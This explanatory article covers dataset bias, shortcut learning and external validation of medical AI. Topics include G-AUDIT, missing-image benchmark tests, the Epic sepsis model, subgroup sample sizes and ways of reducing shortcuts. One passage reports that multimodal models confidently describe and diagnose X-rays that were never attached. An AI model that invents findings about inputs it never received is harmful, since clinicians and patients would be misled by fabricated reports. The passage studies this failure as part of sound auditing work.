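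This was partly because the collections had different purposes, with some favouring city streets and others countryside. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cars, cropped from images in five collections. The classifier correctly identified the source 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

Because of these differences, car classifiers scored lower on images from other collections, averaging 27.5% compared with 53.4% on new images from their own. A score of 100% means that the classifier ranks every photograph with a car above every photograph without one.

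Researchers spent the next decade building much larger and more varied collections. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three of them: YFCC, which contains photographs from Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which come from the wider web. After training on a million images from each, a modern network correctly named the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Twenty volunteers with a machine learning background averaged 45.4%, although they could study labelled examples for as long as they liked. Even a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

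As a control, Liu and He drew three sets at random from a single collection. Networks could memorise which training image belonged to which set, but did no better than chance on new images. The real collections must therefore differ in ways that carry over from training images to new ones.

Liu and He thought many of these differences lay in what the pictures showed. They changed the colours, added noise, blurred the images or shrank them to as small as 32 by 32 pixels, and retrained the network each time. Accuracy stayed between 68% and 81%. They concluded that faint technical traces, such as those left by file compression, were not the main explanation.

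Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that this missed a more durable trace. The original images differ in size between collections. Researchers resize them all to a standard 224 by 224 pixels before training, but resizing leaves marks that depend on the original size. To test this, Saleknia and Sabokrou generated meaningless textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and gave them to three networks trained on real photographs to identify which collection an image came from. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of the textures to DataComp. When the textures were 640 by 640 pixels, a size typical of CC, the networks assigned about half to CC.

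In another experiment, they shrank each photograph, enlarged it again and kept only the difference between the result and the original. Networks trained on these differences identified the source 88% to 89% of the time, slightly more often than networks trained on the photographs. This result is weaker evidence than the one from textures, because the differences also contain the fine edges of whatever is in the picture.

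Saleknia and Sabokrou then tried to compare the collections by content alone. They used DINOv2, a network trained without labels to give similar outputs for different crops of the same picture. They sorted the images into three groups by the similarity of these outputs and checked how well the groups matched the three collections. The best match placed 47.0% of images in the correct collection, which they describe as near chance.

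That description is a little generous. The figure is nearly 14 points above guessing and slightly above what Liu and He's volunteers achieved. The remaining differences also made sense, since the correctly grouped images from CC mostly showed people and interiors, those from DataComp products and text, and those from YFCC outdoor scenes. A simple classifier trained on the same DINOv2 outputs named the source correctly 66.9% of the time. Some of its advantage over grouping by overall similarity probably comes from traces of image size that DINOv2 keeps, but such grouping can also miss smaller differences in content. Image size clearly explains a good deal of the 84.7%, but exactly how much is still unknown.

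### When a technical trace matters

Whether a trace correlates with the label matters more to a deployer than whether it counts as content. Suppose three clinics use cameras with different resolutions but see the same proportion of skin cancers. A network may be able to tell the clinics apart, but this won't help it find cancer. If one clinic is a specialist cancer centre with the newest camera, however, high resolution predicts cancer, and the network can use it as a shortcut, like the hospital's mark in the two-hospital pneumonia study.

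Like the networks in the naming game, a diagnostic network trains on labels, so it can pick up the same traces. An audit that compared only image content would miss the traces most likely to cause trouble. Saleknia and Sabokrou limit their claims to web photographs and say that medical imaging may not yet have a network good enough for their method.

"Name That Dataset" shows that a network can detect where an image came from, but it doesn't show whether knowing this helps to predict the label, which an audit also needs to establish.

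### G-AUDIT, step by step

Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) measure both in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*. They work at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Their method, G-AUDIT, needs the cases $X$ (such as images), the labels $Y$, and a record of each case's attributes $A$, such as the patient's age, the clinic or the year.

The auditor begins with each attribute's utility, meaning how much it reveals about the label:

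$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before the attribute is known, and $H(Y \mid A)$ is what remains afterwards. Drenkow and colleagues rescale the result so that 0 means no link and 1 means the attribute fully determines the label. In the two-hospital X-ray collection, for example, knowing the hospital removes roughly a third of the uncertainty about the pneumonia label. This step requires no images or neural network.

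The auditor next tests detectability, which is how well a network can recover the attribute from the image. The auditor splits the data into several parts, trains a network on all but one of them to predict the attribute, and runs it on the remaining part. Repeating this for each part gives every case a prediction from a network that never trained on it. The auditor then measures how much the predictions reveal about the true attribute.

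This step can make an attribute seem detectable when it is not. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with an earlier version of the method, giving each picture in a skin-lesion collection an invented attribute that was more common among malignant lesions but changed nothing in the pictures. Networks predicted the attribute better than chance by recognising malignancy. When malignant and benign lesions were examined separately, malignancy no longer provided a clue, and the attribute correctly came out as undetectable. This correction suits images whose appearance depends on the disease. Where the data come before the outcome, as when vital signs are used to predict death, it can create false links, so G-AUDIT leaves it out.

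The auditor then ranks the attributes by utility and detectability. Those that rank high on both are the most likely shortcuts, but some will be legitimate clues. Age, for instance, is a risk factor for skin cancer, so a dermatologist has to judge which of the high-ranking attributes are legitimate.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin-lesion images, with each lesion counted as benign or malignant:

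| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image's dimensions rank above every patient attribute. The auditors had already resized and cropped all the images to a single size, so the networks were inferring the original height from traces in the picture, much as in the web collections. Here the traces are also correlated with the diagnosis. Image height has no medical connection with cancer, but it can indicate which camera or clinic the image came from.

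Even attributes with utilities of around 0.05 could substantially affect a network's performance. Drenkow and colleagues tested this by adding an artificial mark that a network could always detect, and varying how closely it followed the diagnosis. They trained a network on each version of the data and tested it twice, once with the mark distributed as in training and once with the link reversed, so that every benign image had the mark and no malignant image did. When the mark's utility matched those of the real attributes, the reversal lowered the AUC by about 0.2.

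This is an estimate of the worst case for one attribute, not a forecast. Few clinics would reverse the link completely, and real attributes are harder to detect than the artificial mark. But a network can combine several attributes, which the estimate doesn't account for.

The 2023 experiments give some reason to trust the ranking. Pavlak and colleagues planted marks of varying visibility in skin images and measured the damage to networks trained on them. The method detected the marks in 32 of 36 combinations, and the four it missed used very light image compression, which had almost no effect on the networks. Among marks with the same utility, the more detectable ones tended to do more harm. Among the real attributes of that collection, the data source ranked as the greatest concern, a problem Pavlak and colleagues believed nobody had documented before.

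The method also works on records without images. Drenkow and colleagues audited 34,386 intensive-care records used to predict death, and many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. A value may be missing because of what the staff already thought about the patient or because of the unit's routine. A network that relies on missing values could fail at a hospital with different recording habits.

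An attribute with a low score can still be a source of bias. Skin colour has a utility of 0.000 because it doesn't predict malignancy in this collection. A network could still perform badly on dark skin if its training data included few examples, and only testing it separately on patients with dark skin would show this.

G-AUDIT's main limitation is that it can flag only recorded attributes. If nobody noted which photographs include a ruler, the ruler will not appear in the ranking, and neither will a trigger that an attacker planted. The skin-lesion audit also excluded every image with a missing attribute. Clinics that keep poor records could therefore drop out of such an audit altogether, and their images may well be the unusual ones.

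### Deleting the part that should matter

An auditor can look for unrecorded cues by removing everything a correct answer should depend on and testing whether a network still beats chance. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes experiments that used only a 20-by-20-pixel patch from the corner of each image. The patches looked blank and contained no part of the object. Networks trained on patches from a face-recognition collection identified the person 87.8% of the time, compared with about 3.6% for guessing. Those trained on patches from Kvasir, a collection of endoscopy images, named the correct category 30.75% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

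The test takes few resources to run and needs no information about how people collected the images. It shows that the background contains a usable cue, but not whether a network trained on whole pictures relies on it. Heat maps can help check this by highlighting the regions that most affect the network's answer. Erukude and colleagues cite a study of COVID-19 detectors in which the highlighted regions were often outside the lungs, and sometimes outside the body or over printed text.

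The patch test works only if some region of the image should be uninformative. In a close-up where diseased tissue fills the frame, there may be no such region to cut out.

### Answering questions about images that are not there

A hospital that buys access to a large general-purpose model usually can't audit the training data, so the test data matter even more. Developers often test these models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. Many medical benchmarks pair an image with a multiple-choice question, and an auditor can ask the model the same questions without the images.

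Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, did this with six models and questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5:

| Questions | Correct with image | Correct without image |
|---|---|---|
| 1,141 from *JAMA* | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| 743 from NEJM | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| 175 from NEJM that clinicians judged to need the image | 66.3% | 37.7% |

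A high score on the *JAMA* questions is poor evidence that a model can read images. Clinicians who reviewed the benchmark thought that most of its questions could be solved from the text, which often describes the patient in detail. A good doctor could solve them the same way, so the *JAMA* result is not necessarily a sign of cheating.

GPT-5's score without images on the 175 NEJM questions is harder to explain, because guessing would give only 20%. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, the model's score without images fell to 20.0%, while its score with images rose to 90.9%. Its success without images had therefore depended on the original options. The model may have learned which answers tend to go with which alternatives, or the published questions may have been in its training data.

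*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on six medical and general benchmarks. Without the images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end of that range.

That percentage includes lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 80% with images and 50% by guessing without them would keep 62.5% of its accuracy. Audits should always report the score expected from guessing next to the score without images.

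Asadi and colleagues also showed that a model can do well on a benchmark using only the wording of its questions and answers. They trained a small language model that cannot process images on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays. On questions held back from training, it beat every leading image-reading model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because it couldn't see the X-rays, it must have learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written. The radiologists had no such training. A model can therefore outscore radiologists on this benchmark without reading any X-rays, and the result doesn't show who is better at reading them.

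How an auditor runs the test affects the result. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy was lower in most categories than when they left the image out without comment. Benchmark designers often use the "guess" version to remove questions that don't need the image, so they probably keep too many of those questions.

Filtering out questions can also distort benchmark scores. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. With five options per question, luck alone would remove about half, since three models guessing independently would all miss only $0.8^3$, or 51%, of the questions. After filtering, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images on a microscopy benchmark fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing.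 The filter had evidently kept many questions on which the models tended to choose a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues say that such scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

### Models that do receive the image

A high score without images doesn't show that a model ignores images when it has them, and Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim this. An experiment by Gu and colleagues is evidence that GPT-5 does use them. They took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they saw as a sign of brittleness. But a model that ignored images would give the same answer before and after the swap, so it could be right at most once per question, and its two scores could add up to at most 100%. GPT-5's scores add up to 135%, so the images must have affected its answers on at least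 a third of the questions, though it used them far from reliably.

A large drop in accuracy without images is also hard to interpret. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the images in 60 Italian medical exam questions with blanks. The accuracy of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, fell by 27.9 points, while that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell by only 2.4. GPT-4o's drop was so large largely because it refused to answer, which is the right response to a blank scan. An auditor who doesn't count refusals separately could mistake them for better use of images.

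Another approach is to keep the image and change the caption. *Medical-Checklist* (Limanond, Suganuma and Okatani, 2026) presents 65,464 tests in which a model sees an image and two captions, one with a single medical term swapped for another. Four specialised medical models did worse than they should have. However, most of the altered captions make no medical sense, so a model with enough medical knowledge could reject many of them without looking at the image. The test should also be run without images to check for this.

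The missing-image experiments also show that if an upload fails in a hospital, a model could produce a convincing report on a scan it never received. Asadi and colleagues asked models 200 questions about images that they had not attached, such as what fracture an X-ray showed. On average, the models described the missing image with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. With the kind of instructions that testers commonly add, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. When asked for a diagnosis, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases far more often than it reported a normal result, and some of those diseases would have required urgent treatment. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently, so a deployer should repeat the test on the exact system it plans to use.

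### What to ask for

Before relying on a test score, a deployer should ask the developer for:

- the sites, dates, devices and patient groups in the data, with the number of cases the developer excluded and the reasons
- an account of who made the labels, how often they disagreed, and how well the labels match a separate measure of the outcome that matters
- a list of the conditions found among the "no disease" cases
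- the utility and detectability of every recorded attribute, an expert's opinion on those that rank high on both, and a list of plausible shortcuts that nobody recorded
- the estimated worst-case loss for each suspicious attribute, and the score of a trivial model that uses only that attribute
- test scores with the image missing or the relevant region blanked out, alongside the ordinary score, the score expected from guessing and the number of refusals
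- evidence that the test cases were not in the training data, or permission for the deployer to test the model on new cases of its own

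## Testing the trained model on new sites and groups of people

An audit can show that a dataset contains a shortcut, but to find out how much worse the trained model will do where the shortcut is missing, a deployer has to run it on people from places that supplied none of the training data. Researchers call this external validation.

Testing at one new site is rarely enough. Zech and colleagues trained one network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from NIH and another on X-rays from Mount Sinai. The NIH network had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH images, 0.725 in Indiana and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The Mount Sinai network had an AUC of 0.802 at Mount Sinai, 0.756 in Indiana and 0.717 at NIH. Each network did significantly worse at the other's hospital, but not in Indiana. Someone who tested only in Indiana might have concluded that both networks would work well at new hospitals, although Indiana had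 too few pneumonia cases for the test to detect anything but a large drop.

The problem was more extreme during the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers had few X-rays of COVID-19 patients and often compared them with images from older collections. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) used 655 X-rays of COVID-19 patients and 1,069 X-rays of other pneumonia patients taken before COVID-19 existed. In data like these, anything that reveals an image's age or source also predicts the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues (2021) found that several COVID-19 detectors seemed accurate on images from familiar sources but failed at new hospitals. For most images, the detectors relied on regions outside the lungs.

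### Decisions to make before the test

The deployer should first freeze the model, so that the tested version is the one that goes into use. If the developer adjusts the model after seeing the results, the test cases have become training data, and the next test needs new ones.

Test sites should differ in ways that could worsen the model's performance. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that a widely used alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A cancer centre would therefore learn little from a good result at a small community hospital.

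The alarm threshold also needs to be set in advance. Zech and colleagues set a separate threshold for each test set so that the network would detect at least 95% of the pneumonia cases in it. This allows a fair comparison of specificities, but it requires knowing which patients have pneumonia. A hospital installing the network has to choose a threshold without that knowledge, and may get a very different sensitivity.

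Finally, the testers have to define the outcome, specify when a prediction counts as timely, and list the groups whose results they will report. The history of the sepsis alarm shows how much these choices matter.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells medical-records software to American hospitals. Hundreds of hospitals used its first sepsis model, which calculated a risk score every 15 minutes. The model was a logistic regression, which is much simpler than a neural network, but everything that went wrong with it can also go wrong with more complex models.

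Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%. It raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, but only 12% of those stays involved sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the model's AUC as 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

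Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies, and discarded scores from after a clinician had acted. A model can otherwise do well in testing by recognising patients whom doctors are already treating. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

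Only 183 of the patients the model caught had not received antibiotics in time. The hospital would therefore have had to handle about 38 alarms for each patient whose treatment the model might have sped up. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in other hospitals' tests of the same model.

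In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model. It was built from decision trees, and each hospital could tune it on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems that had all tuned it first.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
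|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The second version beat the first at all four systems. But if Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer. The two hospitals at the lower end treat many complicated patients, and a smaller share of their sepsis cases began in the emergency department, where sepsis seems easier to predict.

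The last row affects how to interpret the others because, on Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. The model's scores are unreliable for these patients. At Michigan, the remaining patients made up 70% of sepsis cases, so 60% of them is only 42% of all cases.

The AUCs in the table treat each hospital visit as one prediction. When Wong and colleagues instead tested whether each score predicted sepsis within the next four hours, the AUC at Michigan fell to 0.75. Across the four systems, staff would have had to check between 24 and 69 high scores to find one such case.

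A model already in use can also affect the results of its own test. The study counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if staff had ordered both cultures and antibiotics, and an alarm could prompt those orders. The sepsis rate didn't change when the hospitals switched to the new version, which is somewhat reassuring. A cleaner test would record a model's scores without showing them to anyone. These hospitals couldn't do that with both versions because they depended on the alarms for patient care.

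### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% should turn out to be ill. AUC does not measure calibration because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Halving every probability in a well-calibrated model would make the probabilities too low but leave the AUC unchanged.

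To check calibration, testers group patients by their predicted probability of illness and plot the share of each group who are ill against that probability. A perfectly calibrated model gives a straight line with a slope of 1. Zech and colleagues found slopes from 0.047, for the network trained at Mount Sinai and tested at NIH, to 10.4, for the network trained at NIH and tested at Mount Sinai.

The likely reason is that pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai data. Suppose this is the only difference between the hospitals, so that people with pneumonia look the same in both places, and so do people without it. By Bayes' rule, a probability $p$ that is correct where a share $\pi$ of patients are ill then becomes $p'$ where the share is $\pi'$:

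$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

With 34.2% of images labelled as pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH, the last factor is about 0.023. A predicted risk of 50% at Mount Sinai would correspond to a risk of only 2.3% at NIH. To flag everyone with a real risk above 4.8%, the level in the earlier screening example, NIH would have to set the threshold on the uncorrected score at about 68%.

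Adjusting a model's predicted risks for how common the disease is at a new hospital takes one line of code, but hospitals usually differ in other ways too. A deployer should therefore check calibration on local cases after the adjustment. This check should cover each important group separately, because a model can overstate the risk for one group and understate it for another while looking well calibrated overall.

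### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that lets out the air trapped around the lung. The tube is visible on X-rays. An untreated collapse can be fatal, so a detector is most useful for patients who do not yet have a drain.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the public NIH collection. Its overall AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, and labelled the test cases by whether they had one. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain but 0.77 for those without. The overall figure was high because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, meaning that most of these patients were already being treated.

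Such hidden groups can also distort comparisons between men and women. Earlier researchers had found that collapsed-lung detectors worked better for one sex. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reproduced the gap on CheXpert, another public collection of chest X-rays, but found no significant difference once chest drains were equally common in both sexes. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) deals with this problem by sampling the same mix of findings for every demographic group.

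A deployer needs both comparisons, the matched one to help explain a gap and the unmatched one to show how often the model fails for the men and women it will be used on.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, tested MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical reports. They left its image-processing network unchanged and trained simple classifiers on its internal outputs, using the NIH collection. The AUC was 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without, so the drain gap seemed to have nearly disappeared, at 0.03 compared with the earlier 0.17.

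This is weak evidence that newer models ignore drains. The model is different, and each AUC compares ill and healthy patients within the same drain group. If everyone in a comparison has a drain, the drain can't help the model tell ill patients from healthy ones, just as the hospital's mark couldn't help within one hospital. A model could rely heavily on drains and still show a small gap on this test.

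The drain labels were also poor. People had labelled the drains in patients with a collapsed lung, but another network had labelled everyone else, and it assigned a drain to 46% of them. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five unusual images and found that three showed a drain but were labelled "no drain". We can't estimate an error rate from five hand-picked images, but these errors make a gap of 0.03 hard to interpret. The classifiers' probabilities were also too extreme in both groups, slightly more so for patients without drains.

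### Finding groups that nobody recorded

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe ways to look for groups like the patients without drains. Specialists can list the important subtypes in advance and label the test cases, though they may leave a subtype off the list. This labeling showed that a hip-fracture detector with an overall sensitivity of 98.1% had a sensitivity of only 90.0% for subtle fractures. Reviewing the model's errors, as the radiologist did with collapsed lungs, can reveal unexpected patterns but may miss rare ones.

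The third way is to have an algorithm group test cases by the network's internal outputs, then look for groups with many errors. In the collapsed-lung cases, drains were visible in 17% of a high-error group and 84% of a low-error one, so a reviewer would probably have spotted the problem. On a collection of bone X-rays, the same method found nothing useful.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests a reason for such failures. Training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant variation, such as small differences in how a scanner forms an image. That variation may therefore be hard to see in the network's internal outputs even when it causes errors. Sorting by recorded attributes doesn't help either, because hospital records rarely include these differences.

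### Face recognition

Public testing by group has a longer record in face recognition. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs classified 88% to 94% of all the faces correctly, but their error rates were between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Averaging the results by sex or skin colour alone would have hidden part of this difference.

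Those programs guessed a person's sex. In 2019, NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms, which identify people, on about 18 million photographs. It counted false matches, where an algorithm matches photographs of two different people, separately from missed matches, where it fails to match two photographs of the same person. For many algorithms, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common in some groups than in others. The rates were high for African and East Asian faces and low for Eastern European faces. Missed matches varied much less. Several algorithms from China did not have the high false-match rate for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data is part of the cause.

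Error rates still differ widely between groups in some face recognition software that police use. In 2025 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the system that UK police use to search for faces in the Police National Database. The laboratory searched for people who were not in the database, so any match was false. At a low match threshold, the false-match rate was 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

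In a population that is 86% White, 10% Asian and 4% Black, these rates average about 0.65%, but a Black woman could learn very little about her own risk from that average. With a higher threshold, the system would make fewer false matches but also miss more people who are in the database. Testers should therefore report both error rates for each group at the threshold officers will use.

### How many people a subgroup test needs

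Suppose a deployer expects a sensitivity $s$ of 90% in some subgroup and wants to estimate it to within $d = 5$ percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of true cases needed is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, s(1-s)}{d^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.05^2} \approx 139.$$

If 5% of the subgroup are ill, testers have to examine about 2,780 of its members to find 139 cases. If the subgroup is 2% of the population and the testers draw from the whole population at random, they have to sample about 139,000 people.

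Recruiting directly from the subgroup avoids most of that effort. Collecting known cases takes even less, since 139 are enough to estimate sensitivity. But known cases may be more advanced than those the model is meant to detect, or already under treatment, like the patients with chest drains.

Comparing groups takes more cases. If testers estimate the sensitivity in each of two groups to within 5 points, the difference between the two estimates is uncertain by about 7 points. Estimating the difference to within 5 points takes 277 cases in each group. Published subgroup results often use far fewer. The hip-fracture test included only 38 subtle fractures, so its 90.0% sensitivity for those fractures is uncertain by nearly 10 points either way.

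Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a model works equally well in 20 groups and testers check each at the 95% confidence level, on average one group will appear to differ by chance. Testers can reduce these false alarms by naming the main groups in advance and rechecking any unexpected difference on new cases.

Testing a model on more patients from one hospital doesn't show how well it will work at others. In the sepsis study, the AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems, although the uncertainty at each was only about 0.01. A very large test at Michigan would have produced a precise estimate of the AUC there, but that estimate would have been wrong for Cleveland.

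### Identical training, different behaviour

A model that passes all these tests may fail them after retraining, because versions that score equally well on ordinary tests can behave differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, and their medical experiments show how it affects performance on new equipment and different groups of patients.

In one study, researchers trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random seed in the last stage of training. They then tested the copies on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on these images than on the ordinary test set, and the smaller number of images from the new camera did not easily explain this. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration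 on the new one.

The accuracy of ten copies of a skin-condition classifier varied more within some skin types than overall. For one type, with 798 images, this extra variation was unlikely to be due to chance. The darkest type in the analysis had only 109 images, too few to tell whether chance explained the variation.

The effect was larger when they trained 50 copies of a standard photograph classifier. Average accuracy on ordinary photographs was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points between copies. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Copies that did better on ordinary photographs did not reliably do better on the pixelated ones.

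D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for every behaviour the intended use requires. Testers can report results by group, change the source or quality of the inputs, or alter one detail of a case and see whether the model's answer changes.

The last kind of test is easy to run on large language models. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes MedGuard, which tested 16 of them. Some of its tests changed only a patient's race, ethnicity or sex and asked for the risk of death or the cost of care. The average score for consistency across races was 0.11, and no model scored above 0.5. This shows that the models respond to race, but it doesn't show that they give one group worse answers. Death rates and health care costs differ between groups, so an accurate forecast could change with the patient's sex, for example. Whether a hospital should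 allow such a change depends on how it will use the forecast.

A developer can also use these tests to pick the best of several copies of the model. The chosen copy then needs testing on new cases, because the highest score among ten copies is probably due partly to luck.

### Reducing reliance on a shortcut

If testing reveals a shortcut, the developer can try to train a model that depends on it less. Most methods for this require knowing what the shortcut is.

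The simplest correction is rebalancing. If most ill patients in the training images are men and most healthy ones are women, the network is shown ill women and healthy men more often, so that sex no longer predicts the diagnosis. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested this on X-rays of fluid around the lungs. They chose training images so that sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of cases, then tested the networks on images with the link reversed. A network trained without rebalancing had an AUC of 0.46, worse than guessing, and rebalancing raised it to 0.84.

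Müller and Berens also tried separating the features. The network's internal output has two parts, $z_1$ for the diagnosis and $z_2$ for the shortcut, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda D(z_1, z_2),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting both, $D$ measures how much one part reveals about the other and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. The choice of $D$ made a large difference. With one measure, called distance correlation, the AUC was only 0.49 unless they rebalanced the data as well, in which case it was 0.85. Another, based on mutual information, reached 0.85 by itself.

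On the X-rays, separation added almost nothing to rebalancing. On retinal scans with an artificial shortcut, the ordinary network had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.90 after rebalancing and 0.98 after rebalancing with distance correlation. The combination also removed more information about the shortcut. In the X-ray experiment, a simple classifier correctly identified a patient's sex from the diagnostic part of the output 67% of the time after rebalancing alone and 54% of the time after both, compared with 50% for guessing.

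All these methods need a record of the shortcut for every training image. Rebalancing also needs enough images that break the pattern. If every ill patient in the data were male, there would be no images of ill women to show the network more often.

To avoid labelling every image, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) trained a "teacher" network on a small set of images without the shortcut in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*. They then trained a "student" network on the larger, biased collection, penalising it for differing from the teacher in its final answer and its intermediate layers.

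Researchers tested the method on X-rays of collapsed lungs with an artificial mark that matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images. The table shows the gap in sensitivity between test images where the mark matches the diagnosis and those where it doesn't. A gap of 0 means the mark makes no difference to sensitivity, and a gap of 1 means the network catches every case where the mark matches and none where it doesn't.

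| Training method | What the developer needs to know about the shortcut | Gap with a small square as the mark | Gap with faint noise as the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Worst-group training, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss | Which training images have it | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Training twice, with more weight the second time on cases the first network got wrong | Nothing | 0.95 | 0.98 |
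| Pasting patches of training images into each other | Nothing | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| Distillation from a teacher | Which images are free of it, for a small set | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Ordinary training on data without the mark | Not applicable | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Distillation did far better than the other methods, and it helped on X-rays from a different institution. When the square matched the diagnosis in every training image, the student's AUC on those X-rays was 0.76, compared with 0.55 after ordinary training. The gap between the methods narrowed when the square matched the diagnosis less often. The poor result for worst-group training is less conclusive, because Boland and colleagues used recommended settings without adjusting them to their data.

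The main difficulty is finding clean images to train the teacher. Boland and colleagues mostly trained it on 20% of the training data, although as few as 56 skin images still helped. They had added the marks themselves, so they knew which images were clean. Hospital staff could pick out X-rays without a chest drain by eye, but they couldn't screen out a scanner trace that nobody had noticed.

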